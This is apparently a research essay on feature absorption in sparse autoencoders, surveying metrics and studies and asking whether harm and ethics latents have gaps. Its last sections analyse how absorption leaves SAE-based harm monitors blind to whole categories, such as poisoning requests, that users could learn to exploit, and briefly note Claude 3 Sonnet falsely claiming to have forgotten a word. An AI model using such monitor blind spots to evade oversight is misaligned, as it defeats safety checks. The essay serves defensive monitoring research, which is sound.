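*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores SAEs on eight measures, including absorption, and compares more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Its absorption measure keeps the first-letter task but replaces the ablation step with a calculation that needs only the SAE, the activations and the probe. Chanin helped implement it, and the appendix of the original absorption paper had already outlined a similar method.

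The calculation splits up the activation's component along the probe's direction, p. A latent with activation aᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ contributes aᵢ(dᵢ·p) to this component. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total contribution of the other latents that count as absorbing. If the probe classifies the token correctly and M is smaller than the activation's own component along p, the token's score is

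$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The SAE's overall score is the average over all test tokens the probe classifies correctly. The benchmark reports 1 minus this average, so that higher numbers are better.

Suppose a token's activation has a component of 10 along the probe's direction. The main latent contributes 6 and two other latents contribute 2 and 1. The other two supply 3 of the 9 units that the latents contribute, so the score is 3/9, or 0.33. The original procedure would record no absorption here, because the main latent fires. Karvonen and colleagues changed the procedure because they kept finding such cases by hand. In some SAEs, most absorption was partial, shared among several latents, or both.

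The new score also works at every layer. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes it as more consistent across layers than the ablation method. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, used it on all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B to check whether SAEs still work after pruning removes some of the model's weights.

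On this score too, absorption increased as SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents and decreased as L0 rose, though in Matryoshka SAEs it increased only slightly with width. The wider SAEs generally reconstructed activations better, and their latents did better on an automated test of how well a written description predicts when a latent fires. Someone choosing an SAE by those two common measures would tend to choose one with more absorption.

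The benchmark's default settings are very permissive. They count any latent outside the main group as absorbing if its contribution is positive, however small, and ignore negative contributions. With superposition, unrelated directions are rarely at exact right angles, so some unrelated latents will point slightly towards the probe's direction by chance. Suppose the main latent contributes 9 and 50 unrelated latents are active, half contributing 0.04 each and half −0.04. The unrelated contributions cancel out, but the formula counts only the positive ones, which add up to 1. The score is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, even though there is no absorption.

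This probably matters more for estimating how much absorption there is than for comparing SAEs with a similar L0, but comparisons also need care. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's evaluations and found that two should not be used to evaluate SAEs. Most of the others could not reliably distinguish differences between similar SAEs from random variation between training runs. The audit left out the absorption score because that score diagnoses one failure rather than overall quality, so its reliability remains an open question.

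### Do the metrics count too little or too much?

Chanin and Wilken-Smith think their own rate is probably an underestimate. It counts a case only if every main latent is completely silent, which excludes partial absorption, and if one latent has a much larger effect than all the others, which excludes absorption shared among several latents. They accepted these limits because they wanted to establish beyond doubt that absorption exists in real models. To judge whether a latent works as a yes-or-no classifier, they still prefer to count only the cases where it doesn't fire at all.

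Dvořák argues that the newer, projection-based metric can overcount absorption. He applied versions of both metrics to whether a token is capitalised, rather than to spelling. With the projection version, he found a single dominant absorbing latent in 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% when he replaced the real direction with random ones. With the ablation version, he found none in 727 tokens on Gemma 2 2B or in 273 on Gemma 2 9B.

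He also checked some simple explanations for the zeros. The 9B model could do the task, with 91% accuracy. The ablation method found absorption for spelling at the same layer of that model, at a rate of 4.5%. It still found absorption when he made the spelling task harder, lowering accuracy to about 90%.

The 12% appears to be a share of candidate tokens, where absorption was possible because the main latent was inactive, rather than of all capitalised tokens. Spelling scored 53% on the same measure, although its overall absorption rate in his tests averaged about 3%. The capitalisation effect is also small, at about 16 tokens compared with about 4 for random directions, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

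More importantly, the projection version Dvořák used is not SAEBench's default score. He counted a token only if one latent's contribution was at least three times as large as any other's, whereas SAEBench adds up contributions from any number of latents. His result therefore doesn't show that SAEBench's published scores are too high. The zeros don't rule out absorption of capitalisation either, because the ablation method also requires a single dominant latent. Dvořák suspects that the SAE spreads such a common property over several latents.

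His tests do support the more limited claim that a latent can write part of a concept's direction without the model relying on that latent for its answer. A projection score alone is therefore not evidence about what the model uses. The ablation rate also has a weakness, because it depends on how well the model does the task. In his spelling tests, the ablation rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, while the projection rate stayed near 60%.

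### What the absorbing latents look like

In the toy models, one child absorbs one parent, but absorption in real SAEs is messier. In a discussion of their paper, Chanin and Wilken-Smith mention a latent for "assistance" that also fired weakly on "help" and had absorbed both "starts with A" and "starts with H".

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examines the absorbing latents systematically. In one TopK SAE with 4,000 latents, the main latent for tokens starting with S missed 682 test tokens, of which 486 met the study's criterion for absorption. One latent accounted for 306 of these. It fired on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "stasis" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fired on started with S.

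This was typical of the 7,067 absorbing latents the study found across 31 SAEs. About half of the tokens they fired on did not begin with the letter they had absorbed. The study concludes that absorption happens between concepts that overlap without either containing the other. It also reports that none of the absorbing latents fired mainly within the main latent's range, but this is weaker evidence because a latent counts as absorbing only if it fires where the main latent does not.

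The toy experiments did not settle how often a child must appear with its parent for absorption to occur, beyond placing the threshold between 40% and 95% of the time. The 56% for the "st" latent suggests that the threshold may be well below 95%, though the comparison is rough because the study counts each token in the vocabulary once, however common it is in ordinary text. Still, a latent for poison might absorb part of the harm direction even if much of the text about poison were harmless.

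Absorption can also involve many latents. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Most corresponded to words or word stems, often with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Adding one absorbing latent to the main latent would therefore close only a small part of the gap.

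The main latents missed many tokens for reasons other than absorption. They missed 84 Indonesian verbs starting with "ber-" that the probe classified correctly, but another latent had absorbed only one of them. The study attributes the rest to the model, which represents the first letter of these words only weakly. Across the SAEs, the share of a letter's tokens that the main latents missed was almost uncorrelated with the absorption rate (r = 0.15). Counting only the misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired raised the correlation to 0.95.

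Among the TopK SAEs, the probe-based rate had a correlation of 0.975 with a simple count of tokens on which a narrower latent fired and the main latents did not. The count needs labels for the concept but no probe or ablation, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure absorption of a concept other than spelling. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes doing without labels by searching for pairs of latents that have similar effects on the model but never fire on the same token, and reports that the method does not work in practice.

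### Hard and soft absorption in image models

Some of the best evidence on absorption among meaningful categories comes from images. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained six types of SAE on the activations of three image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and the one in Google's Gemma 4 E2B. Because they had no labels, they used 500,000 images to find pairs of latents in which one usually fired whenever the other did, and treated these as parent and child. "Tennis" and "tennis racket" would be such a pair. They then tested the pairs on another 500,000 images.

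They distinguish two forms of absorption. In hard absorption, the child fires and the parent is silent. Their activation-implication score measures how often this is avoided:

$$P(\text{parent active} \mid \text{child active})$$

In soft absorption, both latents fire, but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. The conditional-correlation score used to detect this is the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its strongest active child, across all images on which at least one child is active. If more evidence for a tennis racket is also more evidence for tennis, the score should be clearly positive.

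Soft absorption follows from the weights in Chanin and Wilken-Smith's proof once the child feature can vary in strength. Let the activation be f₁ + cf₂, where c is the strength of the child feature. The parent latent's activation is then

$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + c f_2) = 1 - \delta c$$

With δ = 0.5, the parent latent is 0.75 when the child's strength is 0.5, and 0.25 when the child's strength is 1.5. The parent feature itself is equally strong in both cases, and the reconstruction is still exact, as in the proof.

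In the standard TopK SAEs, Grandien and colleagues found sensible groupings but low conditional correlation, so the activation strengths of parent and child features were largely inconsistent. Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption but remained prone to soft absorption, as did an SAE type with a built-in hierarchy, even though its parent and child features fired together consistently. The pattern was broadly the same for all three encoders, which suggests that it is caused by SAE training rather than by the particular model.

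The study can't show how common hard absorption is, because a parent latent that didn't activate on most images of its child would never have been matched with that child, so the worst cases are missing. Low correlation is also not always a fault. Grandien and colleagues point out that a model's confidence that a picture shows an egg may be higher than its confidence that the picture has anything to do with chickens. But a threshold-based alarm would still be vulnerable to soft absorption, because the most blatant examples of a specific harm could produce the weakest signal in the general latent.

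### Semantic categories in language models

Nearly all published absorption rates for language models concern spelling, as Dvořák notes. He also tested last letters and found rates similar to or somewhat higher than those for first letters. Capitalisation, like spelling, is not a category of meaning.

The closest thing to a semantic test is a small part of *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. The study compared 1,628 concepts, most defined by spelling, such as "starts with T" and "starts with TW". It represented each concept by the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the concept's tokens, then checked whether a narrow concept's latent fired mainly on tokens where the broader concept's latent also fired. For two-letter prefixes, this check failed in 27% of pairs, compared with 1.4% for random groups of tokens of the same size. The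 latent chosen for "starts with T" responded to a T near the start of a token, and the other letters' latents behaved similarly, so the prefix "tw" fell under W instead of T.

The list also included 16 sets of English words, such as weekdays and months, each belonging to a broader group such as "time". These sets often had their own latents. In 60% of cases, the set's latent lay outside the range of the broader group's latent, compared with 13% for random subsets.

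This shows that SAEs often don't reproduce human categories, but it is not an absorption rate. The study did not check whether the weekday latent carried the "time" direction. The result also doesn't mean that the "time" latent failed to fire on weekdays. Depending on the kind of concept, the broader latent fired on at least 70% of the narrower concept's tokens in 78% to 98% of cases. A weekday latent can also lie outside the range of "time" just because it fires on other things too.

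## Whether harm and ethics concepts are prone to absorption

Chanin and Wilken-Smith measured absorption on spelling, and none of the studies of harm and ethics latents described below repeats the measurement for harm, toxicity, bias or deception. The claim that a "harmful request" latent has similar gaps is therefore an inference. Its strength depends on how well harm and ethics concepts meet the conditions that lead to absorption in theory and in toy models. There are four:

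1. The model has a general direction for the concept. If requests about poisoning and requests about fraud had no direction in common, a "poison" latent would have nothing to absorb.
2. The specific cases imply the general concept. Whenever a specific case appears without it, an absorbing latent adds a direction that the activation doesn't contain, which increases the reconstruction error.
3. The specific cases have latents of their own, because only another latent can take over the general direction.
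4. The specific cases are common enough in the SAE's training data. Rare cases don't get a latent, and absorbing them would barely reduce the loss.

### Broad and narrow harm latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best evidence for a general harm direction comes from Claude 3 Sonnet's refusal when Templeton and colleagues asked it how to synthesize methamphetamine. The latent that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply was a broad one, active on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

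This is also weak evidence against absorption. The attribution score multiplies a latent's activation by the estimated effect of its decoder direction on the output, so an inactive latent scores zero. The broad latent must have fired on this request, even though the SAEs also include a latent for developing methamphetamine. Absorption was therefore not complete here, but this was a single prompt, and the broad latent may still have fired more weakly than it should.

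Templeton and colleagues also list about 90 latents that may matter for safety, with labels written mostly by Claude. Broad and narrow harm latents appear within the same SAE:

| SAE | Some broad latents | Some narrow latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million latents | Harm and abuse of several kinds; criminal behaviour of various kinds | Making weapons or drugs; planning terrorist attacks; phishing; enriching nuclear material |
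| 34 million latents | Violence, illegality, discrimination and other unethical content; violence, malice, hatred and threats | Making drugs; bomb-making; scam emails; nerve agents; smallpox |

Many specific harms therefore have their own latents. To detect absorption, one would need to know whether the "criminal behaviour" latent fires on phishing, and the labels don't show that.

Templeton and colleagues studied how common a concept must be to get its own latent, using 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An SAE was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data reached roughly one divided by the number of latents that ever fire. About 12 million latents fire in the largest SAE, so its threshold was around one appearance in 12 million tokens. Fraud, drug dealing and threats are surely much more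 common than that in web text, but the steps for making a particular nerve agent may not be. If harms follow the same rule, everyday crimes are the most likely to have latents that could absorb the general direction, and larger SAEs would also have latents for rarer crimes.

However, the SAEs' training text contained no conversations between a user and an assistant. The SAEs would have learned about poison and fraud as topics, but much less about users asking for help with them. An SAE trained this way may have a good latent for text about poison but none for requests for help poisoning someone.

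Templeton and colleagues state that many of these latents seem plausibly useful for safety, but that their work does not show that any of them are. They also had trouble measuring recall. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but they report no similar check for the harm latents.

Templeton and colleagues also describe a latent for errors in code, which fires on misspelled variables, division by zero and invalid inputs, and works across Python, C and Scheme. Its label is very broad, but they suspect that many other latents represent different kinds of code errors. A broad harm latent could likewise have impressive examples while it remains uncertain how much harm it covers.

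### Safe-SAIL's 1,758 safety latents

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, specifically to find safety latents. The training data consisted of queries and responses about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism, so specific harms are much more common in it than in ordinary web text. Their database has explanations for 1,758 safety latents from five layers.

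To find these latents, they took queries containing a concept such as violence and had a language model rewrite each one to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible. They counted how often each latent fired on the originals and on the rewrites, and kept those with precision above 0.75 and recall above 0.2. They then had a reasoning model write an explanation of each remaining latent from examples.

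The recall threshold is very low. For example, given 100 pairs about violence, a latent that fires on 21 originals and 5 rewrites passes with 81% precision and 21% recall. Weng and colleagues chose these thresholds because a safety latent typically represents one sub-concept within a broader theme, with high precision and low recall.

This observation is not evidence of absorption. A latent for knife attacks should not fire on most violent text, so its low recall for violence is expected. Absorption would require a general violence latent that fails to fire on knife attacks because the knife-attack latent fires instead. The filter would also remove the worst cases of absorption, since a general latent that had lost four fifths of its range to narrower ones would not pass.

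General latents do turn up alongside specific ones. In a map of latents for adult content, Weng and colleagues show one labelled "General adult content" near others for platforms, website addresses, tags and slang. But absorption happens only between latents in the same SAE. The map combines latents from five SAEs, so it can't show on its own that the general latent shares an SAE with any of the specific ones.

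The way they chose their SAE could make absorption more likely. They compared TopK SAEs trained at the same point in the model, each with 20,480 latents, and counted the safety latents in each:

| Active latents per token | Safety latents found |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

They preferred the SAE with 200 active latents because it had the most safety latents and the most detailed explanations. An SAE with many narrow harm latents also has many latents that could absorb a broad one. But 200 is a fairly high L0, and absorption in the spelling tests was much rarer at high L0. It is hard to guess which effect is stronger.

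One of their case studies looks rather like absorption. They asked the model what 20 pornographic websites are mainly for and recorded the activations of three latents related to adult content. For most sites, at least some of the latents fired when the model was confident that the site was pornographic. For onlyfans.com, the model was confident but all three latents barely fired. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model either relied on other latents or only weakly associates the site with explicit content.

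The first explanation could be absorption, for example if a latent for the site itself included the adult-content direction. Weng and colleagues did not test this with a dense probe for adult content, so the example is only suggestive.

A safety latent can also fail to fire for a quite different reason. When Weng and colleagues gave the model malicious prompts about child sexual abuse in Hindi, it didn't refuse, and the relevant latents fired weakly or not at all. They conclude that the model doesn't understand these concepts in Hindi. If so, the general direction is missing from the activation, and a dense probe would probably fail too.

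### Directions and latents for five moral foundations

Harm is only one part of ethics. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for general directions using Moral Foundations Theory, which comes from psychology and divides moral concerns into five kinds: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. Care covers both kindness and cruelty, so it is the closest to harm. They tested 14 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

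For each foundation, they used about 200 one-sentence scenarios, plus about as many that break a social convention without being immoral. They recorded the activation at the last token of each scenario and took the difference in means:

$$v = \text{mean activation (foundation)} - \text{mean activation (convention)}$$

They then scaled v to length one. This gives a dense vector for each foundation at each layer, without using an SAE.

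Yu and colleagues tested the vectors by projecting Reddit posts onto them, using posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, the vectors separated posts about each of the five foundations from the comparison posts, but only modestly. One measure of separation, AUC, is the chance that a random post about the foundation scores higher than a random comparison post, so guessing would give 0.5. Even at the layer where separation was greatest, the median AUC across base models was 0.61 for Authority, the best foundation, and 0.56 for Loyalty, the worst.

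The directions also depend on the layer. Averaged over the foundations, moral posts scored lower than the comparison posts at 33% of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and at 4% in the instruction-tuned version. These models seem to have general moral directions, but vectors estimated from short scenarios capture them only weakly. A stronger classifier might do much better.

Yu and colleagues see their results as evidence against the theory that all moral judgement is about harm, because the moral foundations have separable directions. If they are right, there may be less of a common direction than expected for a "wrongdoing in general" latent to represent. But each vector is a difference from a baseline, and separable directions can still share a component, so the study doesn't settle whether these models represent wrongness in general.

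#### The latents closest to each direction

Public SAEs were available for four of the models. At every fourth layer, Yu and colleagues ranked latents by the cosine similarity between their decoder direction and each foundation's vector, and kept the top ten. GPT-5.1 described each latent using the examples that activated it most strongly in 50,000 web documents. Five people checked the descriptions that assigned a latent to a foundation and corrected about 8% of them.

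Most of the resulting labels are narrow. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the latents for Care include ones for atrocities, pollution, child protection online and disease prevention. Specific cases clearly have their own latents, but there is less evidence of a general latent, especially for Fairness. Two of the Fairness latents respond to the quality of scientific studies and to laws and policies, which are only distantly related to unfair treatment. The researchers obtained no confident labels for Loyalty, which they attribute to the small sample of documents.

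The labels may be unreliable. Yu and colleagues cite one latent in the text as an example of emotional distress, but their list describes it as responding to organizational management systems.

#### Steering with the dense vector and with ten latents

Yu and colleagues next tested whether these directions affect what the model says. They added a multiple of a direction to the activation at the last token:

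$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The multiple, α, ranged up to 20% of the activation's typical length in both directions. The researchers then had the model fill in a standard questionnaire on moral foundations and measured how steeply its ratings changed with α. They tested both the dense vector and the sum of the ten closest latents' decoder directions, scaled to length one.

| | Dense vector | Sum of ten latents |
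|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 14 | 4 |
| Main result | Ratings changed almost linearly, in the intended direction, in 68 of 70 cases | Ratings changed more steeply than with the dense vector in 17 of 20 cases |
| Change in general-knowledge score of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at the strongest settings | −0.6 and −0.3 points | −3.4 and −3.45 points |

Each case is one foundation in one model. A line fitted through the 20 shared cases had a slope of 2.57, so where the dense vector's effect was one unit larger, the effect of the ten latents tended to be about two and a half units larger.

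The comparison probably makes the latents look somewhat better than they are. Yu and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each method, and activations are longer in later layers, so the same relative strength can mean a larger change there. In the Llama model, the latents also damaged general knowledge more. Still, the main finding seems sound: ten latents chosen for their alignment with a moral direction can change the model's answers to moral questions.

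This says little about a single broad latent, because Yu and colleagues never steered with one. A sum can work well even if every latent in it is a poor match. Suppose each of ten decoder directions has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the foundation's vector, and the rest of each direction is at right angles to all the others. The shared parts add up to 10 × 0.2 = 2, while the unrelated parts partly average out, to √(10 × 0.96) ≈ 3.1. The sum then has a cosine similarity of

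$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 3.1^2}} \approx 0.54$$

with the vector, nearly three times that of any one latent.

The steering experiment also can't detect even severe absorption, because it uses only decoder directions. A latent that never fires on half the cases it should cover can still have a decoder direction that works very well for steering. The method would tend to select absorbing latents, since their decoder directions contain part of the general direction.

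Yu and colleagues did not measure recall, which would have required counting how often a latent fires on labelled moral text. That test would be interesting for their SAEs because the two for instruction-tuned models have about 131,000 latents with 64 active per token, and the spelling results suggest that wide, sparse SAEs like these have the most absorption.

### Topics, verdicts and exceptions

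Unlike spelling, ethical concepts have exceptions. The token "short" always starts with S, but killing is not always wrong. How much these exceptions matter depends on whether a harm latent represents a topic or a verdict. A text fits the topic if it discusses violence, crime or suffering, but it fits the verdict only if someone is doing or requesting something wrong.

| Text | Is harm or deception the topic? | Is someone doing or requesting something wrong? |
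|---|---|---|
| A request for help poisoning a colleague | Yes | Yes |
| A news report of a killing in self-defence | Yes | Usually not |
| A request for a murder scene in a novel | Yes | No |
| A story about a lie told to spare a friend's feelings | Yes | People disagree |

The theory predicts absorption at the topic level, much as in spelling, because the specific cases almost always imply the general concept. It predicts partial absorption at the verdict level, since a latent for killing often fires when the killing isn't clearly wrong.

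Most of the latents found so far seem to be about topics. One of Weng and colleagues' examples of terrorism describes a shooting game, and the rewritten version only replaces terrorists with enemy forces. Yu and colleagues illustrate a latent for extreme suffering and atrocity with a text about rabbits killed by maggots, which involves suffering but no wrongdoer. Templeton and colleagues' latent for gender bias in professions fires on plain statements that most nurses are women.

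Deception shows the difference most clearly. Templeton and colleagues found latents for people fooling others and for institutions misleading the public. When they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it said it had, although it can't. They noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. They don't report whether any deception latent fired, and there is no reason to assume that a latent for stories about liars would fire when the model itself says something untrue.

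#### How many exceptions it takes

The weights in Chanin and Wilken-Smith's proof can be used to estimate how exceptions limit absorption under an L1 penalty. Let q be the share of the child's appearances on which the parent is also present. Absorbing a fraction δ of the parent reduces the penalty by λδ when both are present, and causes a squared error of δ² when the child appears alone. The part of the loss that depends on δ, per appearance of the child, is

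$$-q\lambda\delta + (1-q)\delta^2$$

This is lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{q\lambda}{2(1-q)}$$

or at δ = 1 if the formula gives a higher value. Setting λ to 0.035 reproduces the toy result for 5% exceptions. Here is what the same λ gives for a verdict-level harm latent and a child latent for killing:

| Share of text about killing that involves wrongdoing | δ | Harm latent's activation on wrongful killings |
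|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.98 |

On this calculation, absorption is complete only if fewer than about 2% of cases are exceptions, and it has little effect once a fifth are. Verdict-level latents would then be largely unaffected, because far more than a fifth of text about killing is probably news, history or fiction in which nobody is asking for help with a crime.

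Real SAEs seem to absorb features despite many more exceptions. In the spelling tests, the "st" latent absorbed "starts with S" although only 56% of the tokens it fired on started with S. The SAE in that test was a TopK SAE, which has no λ. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees a slot for another latent, and this benefit may outweigh a larger error. The table is therefore a better guide to the trend than to the amounts.

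Whether a text counts as an exception also depends on how the model represents it rather than on ethics. If the model's harm direction is just as active on a detective novel as on a murder confession, the novel is not an exception for the SAE. Running a dense probe for harm on fiction and accounts of self-defence would show how often the direction is actually absent.

The specific latents also vary in precision. A latent for poison fires in many harmless contexts, but a latent for requests to poison someone would almost always imply a harmful request. SAEs trained on conversations are more likely to have latents of the second kind. Training on conversations might therefore produce both a better "harmful request" latent and more specific latents that could absorb it completely.

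### How far the spelling results carry over

All four conditions probably hold for topic-level harm in a wide, sparse SAE. The argument that absorption lowers the loss applies whatever the directions mean, and Grandien and colleagues found the soft form of absorption among ordinary visual categories. It would be surprising if broad harm latents had no absorption at all.

The amount of absorption is much harder to predict. The latents that absorb a letter feature mostly cover one word or word stem each, so each leaves a small gap. A latent for drugs or fraud could absorb a large part of a harm latent's range, which would leave fewer but larger gaps.

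Absorption may be less likely, however, to hide a whole harmful request than a single token. The spelling tests use one token, but a harmful request has many, and a broad latent could fire on any of them. If it misses "arsenic", it might still fire on "kill". Suppose it misses 35% of relevant tokens, the highest figure in the spelling results for TopK SAEs described earlier, and a request has three such tokens. If the misses were independent, it would miss the whole request only 0.35³, or about 4%, of the time. They probably aren't independent, since a request about poisoning may activate the same "poison" latent throughout, so the true figure could be between 4% and 35%.

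Dvořák looked for absorption of capitalisation with the ablation method and didn't find it. This is a further reason for caution, because it suggests that the absorption rates for spelling don't carry over even to another simple property of tokens. The exceptions weaken the inference further for verdict-level harm. The inference is weakest for concepts such as fairness, because it isn't clear that SAEs have a general latent for them. Someone looking for an "unfair treatment" latent may be more likely to find that the concept has split into narrower latents.

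Measuring absorption in harm features directly looks feasible. With a dense probe for harm in general and a set of harmful and harmless texts labelled by type of harm, researchers could count the harmful texts that the probe detects where a narrow latent fires but the broad one does not. Weng and colleagues already have 10,000 pairs of queries and a benchmark with more than 70 categories of risk. Reporting the recall of their broadest latents for each category would be a good start.

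## What absorption does to monitoring with a broad harm latent

The simplest monitor built from an SAE raises an alarm whenever one broad harm latent fires above a threshold. Suppose developers test such a monitor on 1,000 harmful prompts, 100 from each of ten categories. The broad latent fires on all of them except the 100 about poisoning, because a "poison" latent has fully absorbed that category. The monitor's recall is 90% overall but zero for poisoning.

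A monitor with 90% recall may be acceptable if its misses are independent. Each harmful prompt would have a 10% chance of getting through, so someone who sent five would have a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of escaping notice on all of them. But if absorption keeps the harm latent from firing on prompts about poisoning, someone who sends five of those escapes notice every time. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the latent's activation is zero. It would help with partial absorption, but would also cause more false alarms.

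If other latents absorb three more categories, overall recall falls to 60%. Overall recall also depends on what people ask for. If half of harmful requests were about poisoning, instead of a tenth, recall would be 50% with only that category absorbed. Requests could shift this way if users learned which ones go unnoticed.

Routine checks are unlikely to reveal the gap. Reviewers who check the alarms will find them all correct. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a tenth of those are about poisoning. Reviewers would then have to read about 10,000 requests that raised no alarm to find one missed poisoning request.

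Summary scores such as AUC, where guessing scores 0.5, can look good too. If the latent fires on every harmful prompt except the 100 poisoning prompts, and on no harmless prompts, its AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, because ties count as half.

Gupte and colleagues give an example in which one latent fires on seven of the ten tokens that have some property, and other latents cover the remaining three. They don't consider those three pure false negatives, because the SAE still represents them. That is reasonable for judging an SAE, but an alarm that uses only the main latent would miss all three.

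### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which comes close to directly testing harm latents as monitors. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

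The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, which are texts meant to get around a model's refusals, for example by asking it to play a character. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count the words in that text.

They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from a different distribution. These prompts came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new harmless wrappers. One of the datasets contains harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The training set had 4,046 prompts and the validation set had 1,014.

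| Classifier | Prompts like the training data | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Much worse, even on the training set | Below the dense probe, though close in some cases |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Within 0.003 of the ordinary dense probe | 0.039 to 0.048 below it |

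Recall for each category of harm would have been much better evidence about absorption than an AUC. An AUC doesn't show how many harmful prompts a monitor would miss at a particular threshold, or whether the misses fall mainly in certain kinds of harm.

Single latents fell short even when Smith and colleagues used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, so a latent could miss one token and still count if it fired on another. They got similar results using only the activations at the token that ends the user's turn, where the model seems to collect information about the whole request.

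The public SAEs for this chat model were trained on web text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe, which suggests that much of the original shortfall came from a lack of suitable latents rather than from absorption.

The comparison also slightly favours the dense probe. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental clues from the data. Without the SAE, they might have missed these clues, and the dense probe could have relied on them even though they don't carry over to new prompts.

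### Results on 113 other tasks

The result extends beyond harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and four other standard methods on the model's full activations.

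One study tested what SAEs would add for someone who already had the standard methods. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data, first without SAE classifiers and then with them included. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE classifier did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE classifiers slightly lowered average test performance. SAEs gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

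Kantamneni and colleagues also tried reading latents across the whole prompt, as a monitor would. On a sample of 60 tasks, this raised the share on which SAE classifiers beat the standard methods from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could use the whole prompt too.

SAE classifiers often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A harm latent with the same limitation would miss every harmful request in some languages, even if its English examples looked good. Another latent may have carried the "living room" direction in French, which would make this a case of splitting or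 absorption, but the researchers did not look for one.

Other results from the study give mixed evidence about absorption. Classifiers worked better on SAEs with a higher L0, which have less absorption. But the number of latents in the SAE mattered little, even though wider SAEs have more absorption. Eight types of SAE, including the Matryoshka type designed to reduce absorption, showed no statistically significant improvement over time. However, each classifier in this comparison used 16 latents, which could include some of the absorbing ones, so it could do well even if absorption had badly damaged the main latent.

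### How much of the shortfall is due to absorption

In an exchange about the DeepMind results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed that such experiments test how well SAEs decompose activations. Marks argued that a classifier limited to a few latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe, even if the SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable latents. On this view, the experiments instead test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. Marks thinks a fairer test of interpretability would let people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on what the latents mean.

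Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the probing result was only one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs, along with absorption, missing features and low sensitivity. Nanda would have accepted SAE classifiers slightly worse than dense probes, but thought the large gap suggested that the SAEs hadn't found the right concept, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor. Another commenter in the thread with Marks suggested that an SAE might find the model's own version of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's.

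Marks seems right that the experiments don't isolate the quality of the decomposition. Smith and colleagues themselves became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat dense probes on shifted data. This makes little difference to someone choosing a monitor, who needs to know how many harmful prompts it will catch, but it matters a lot for explaining why a latent misses them. If the model has no single feature for harmful intent, a perfect SAE would have no latent for it, and the best single latent would fail even without absorption.

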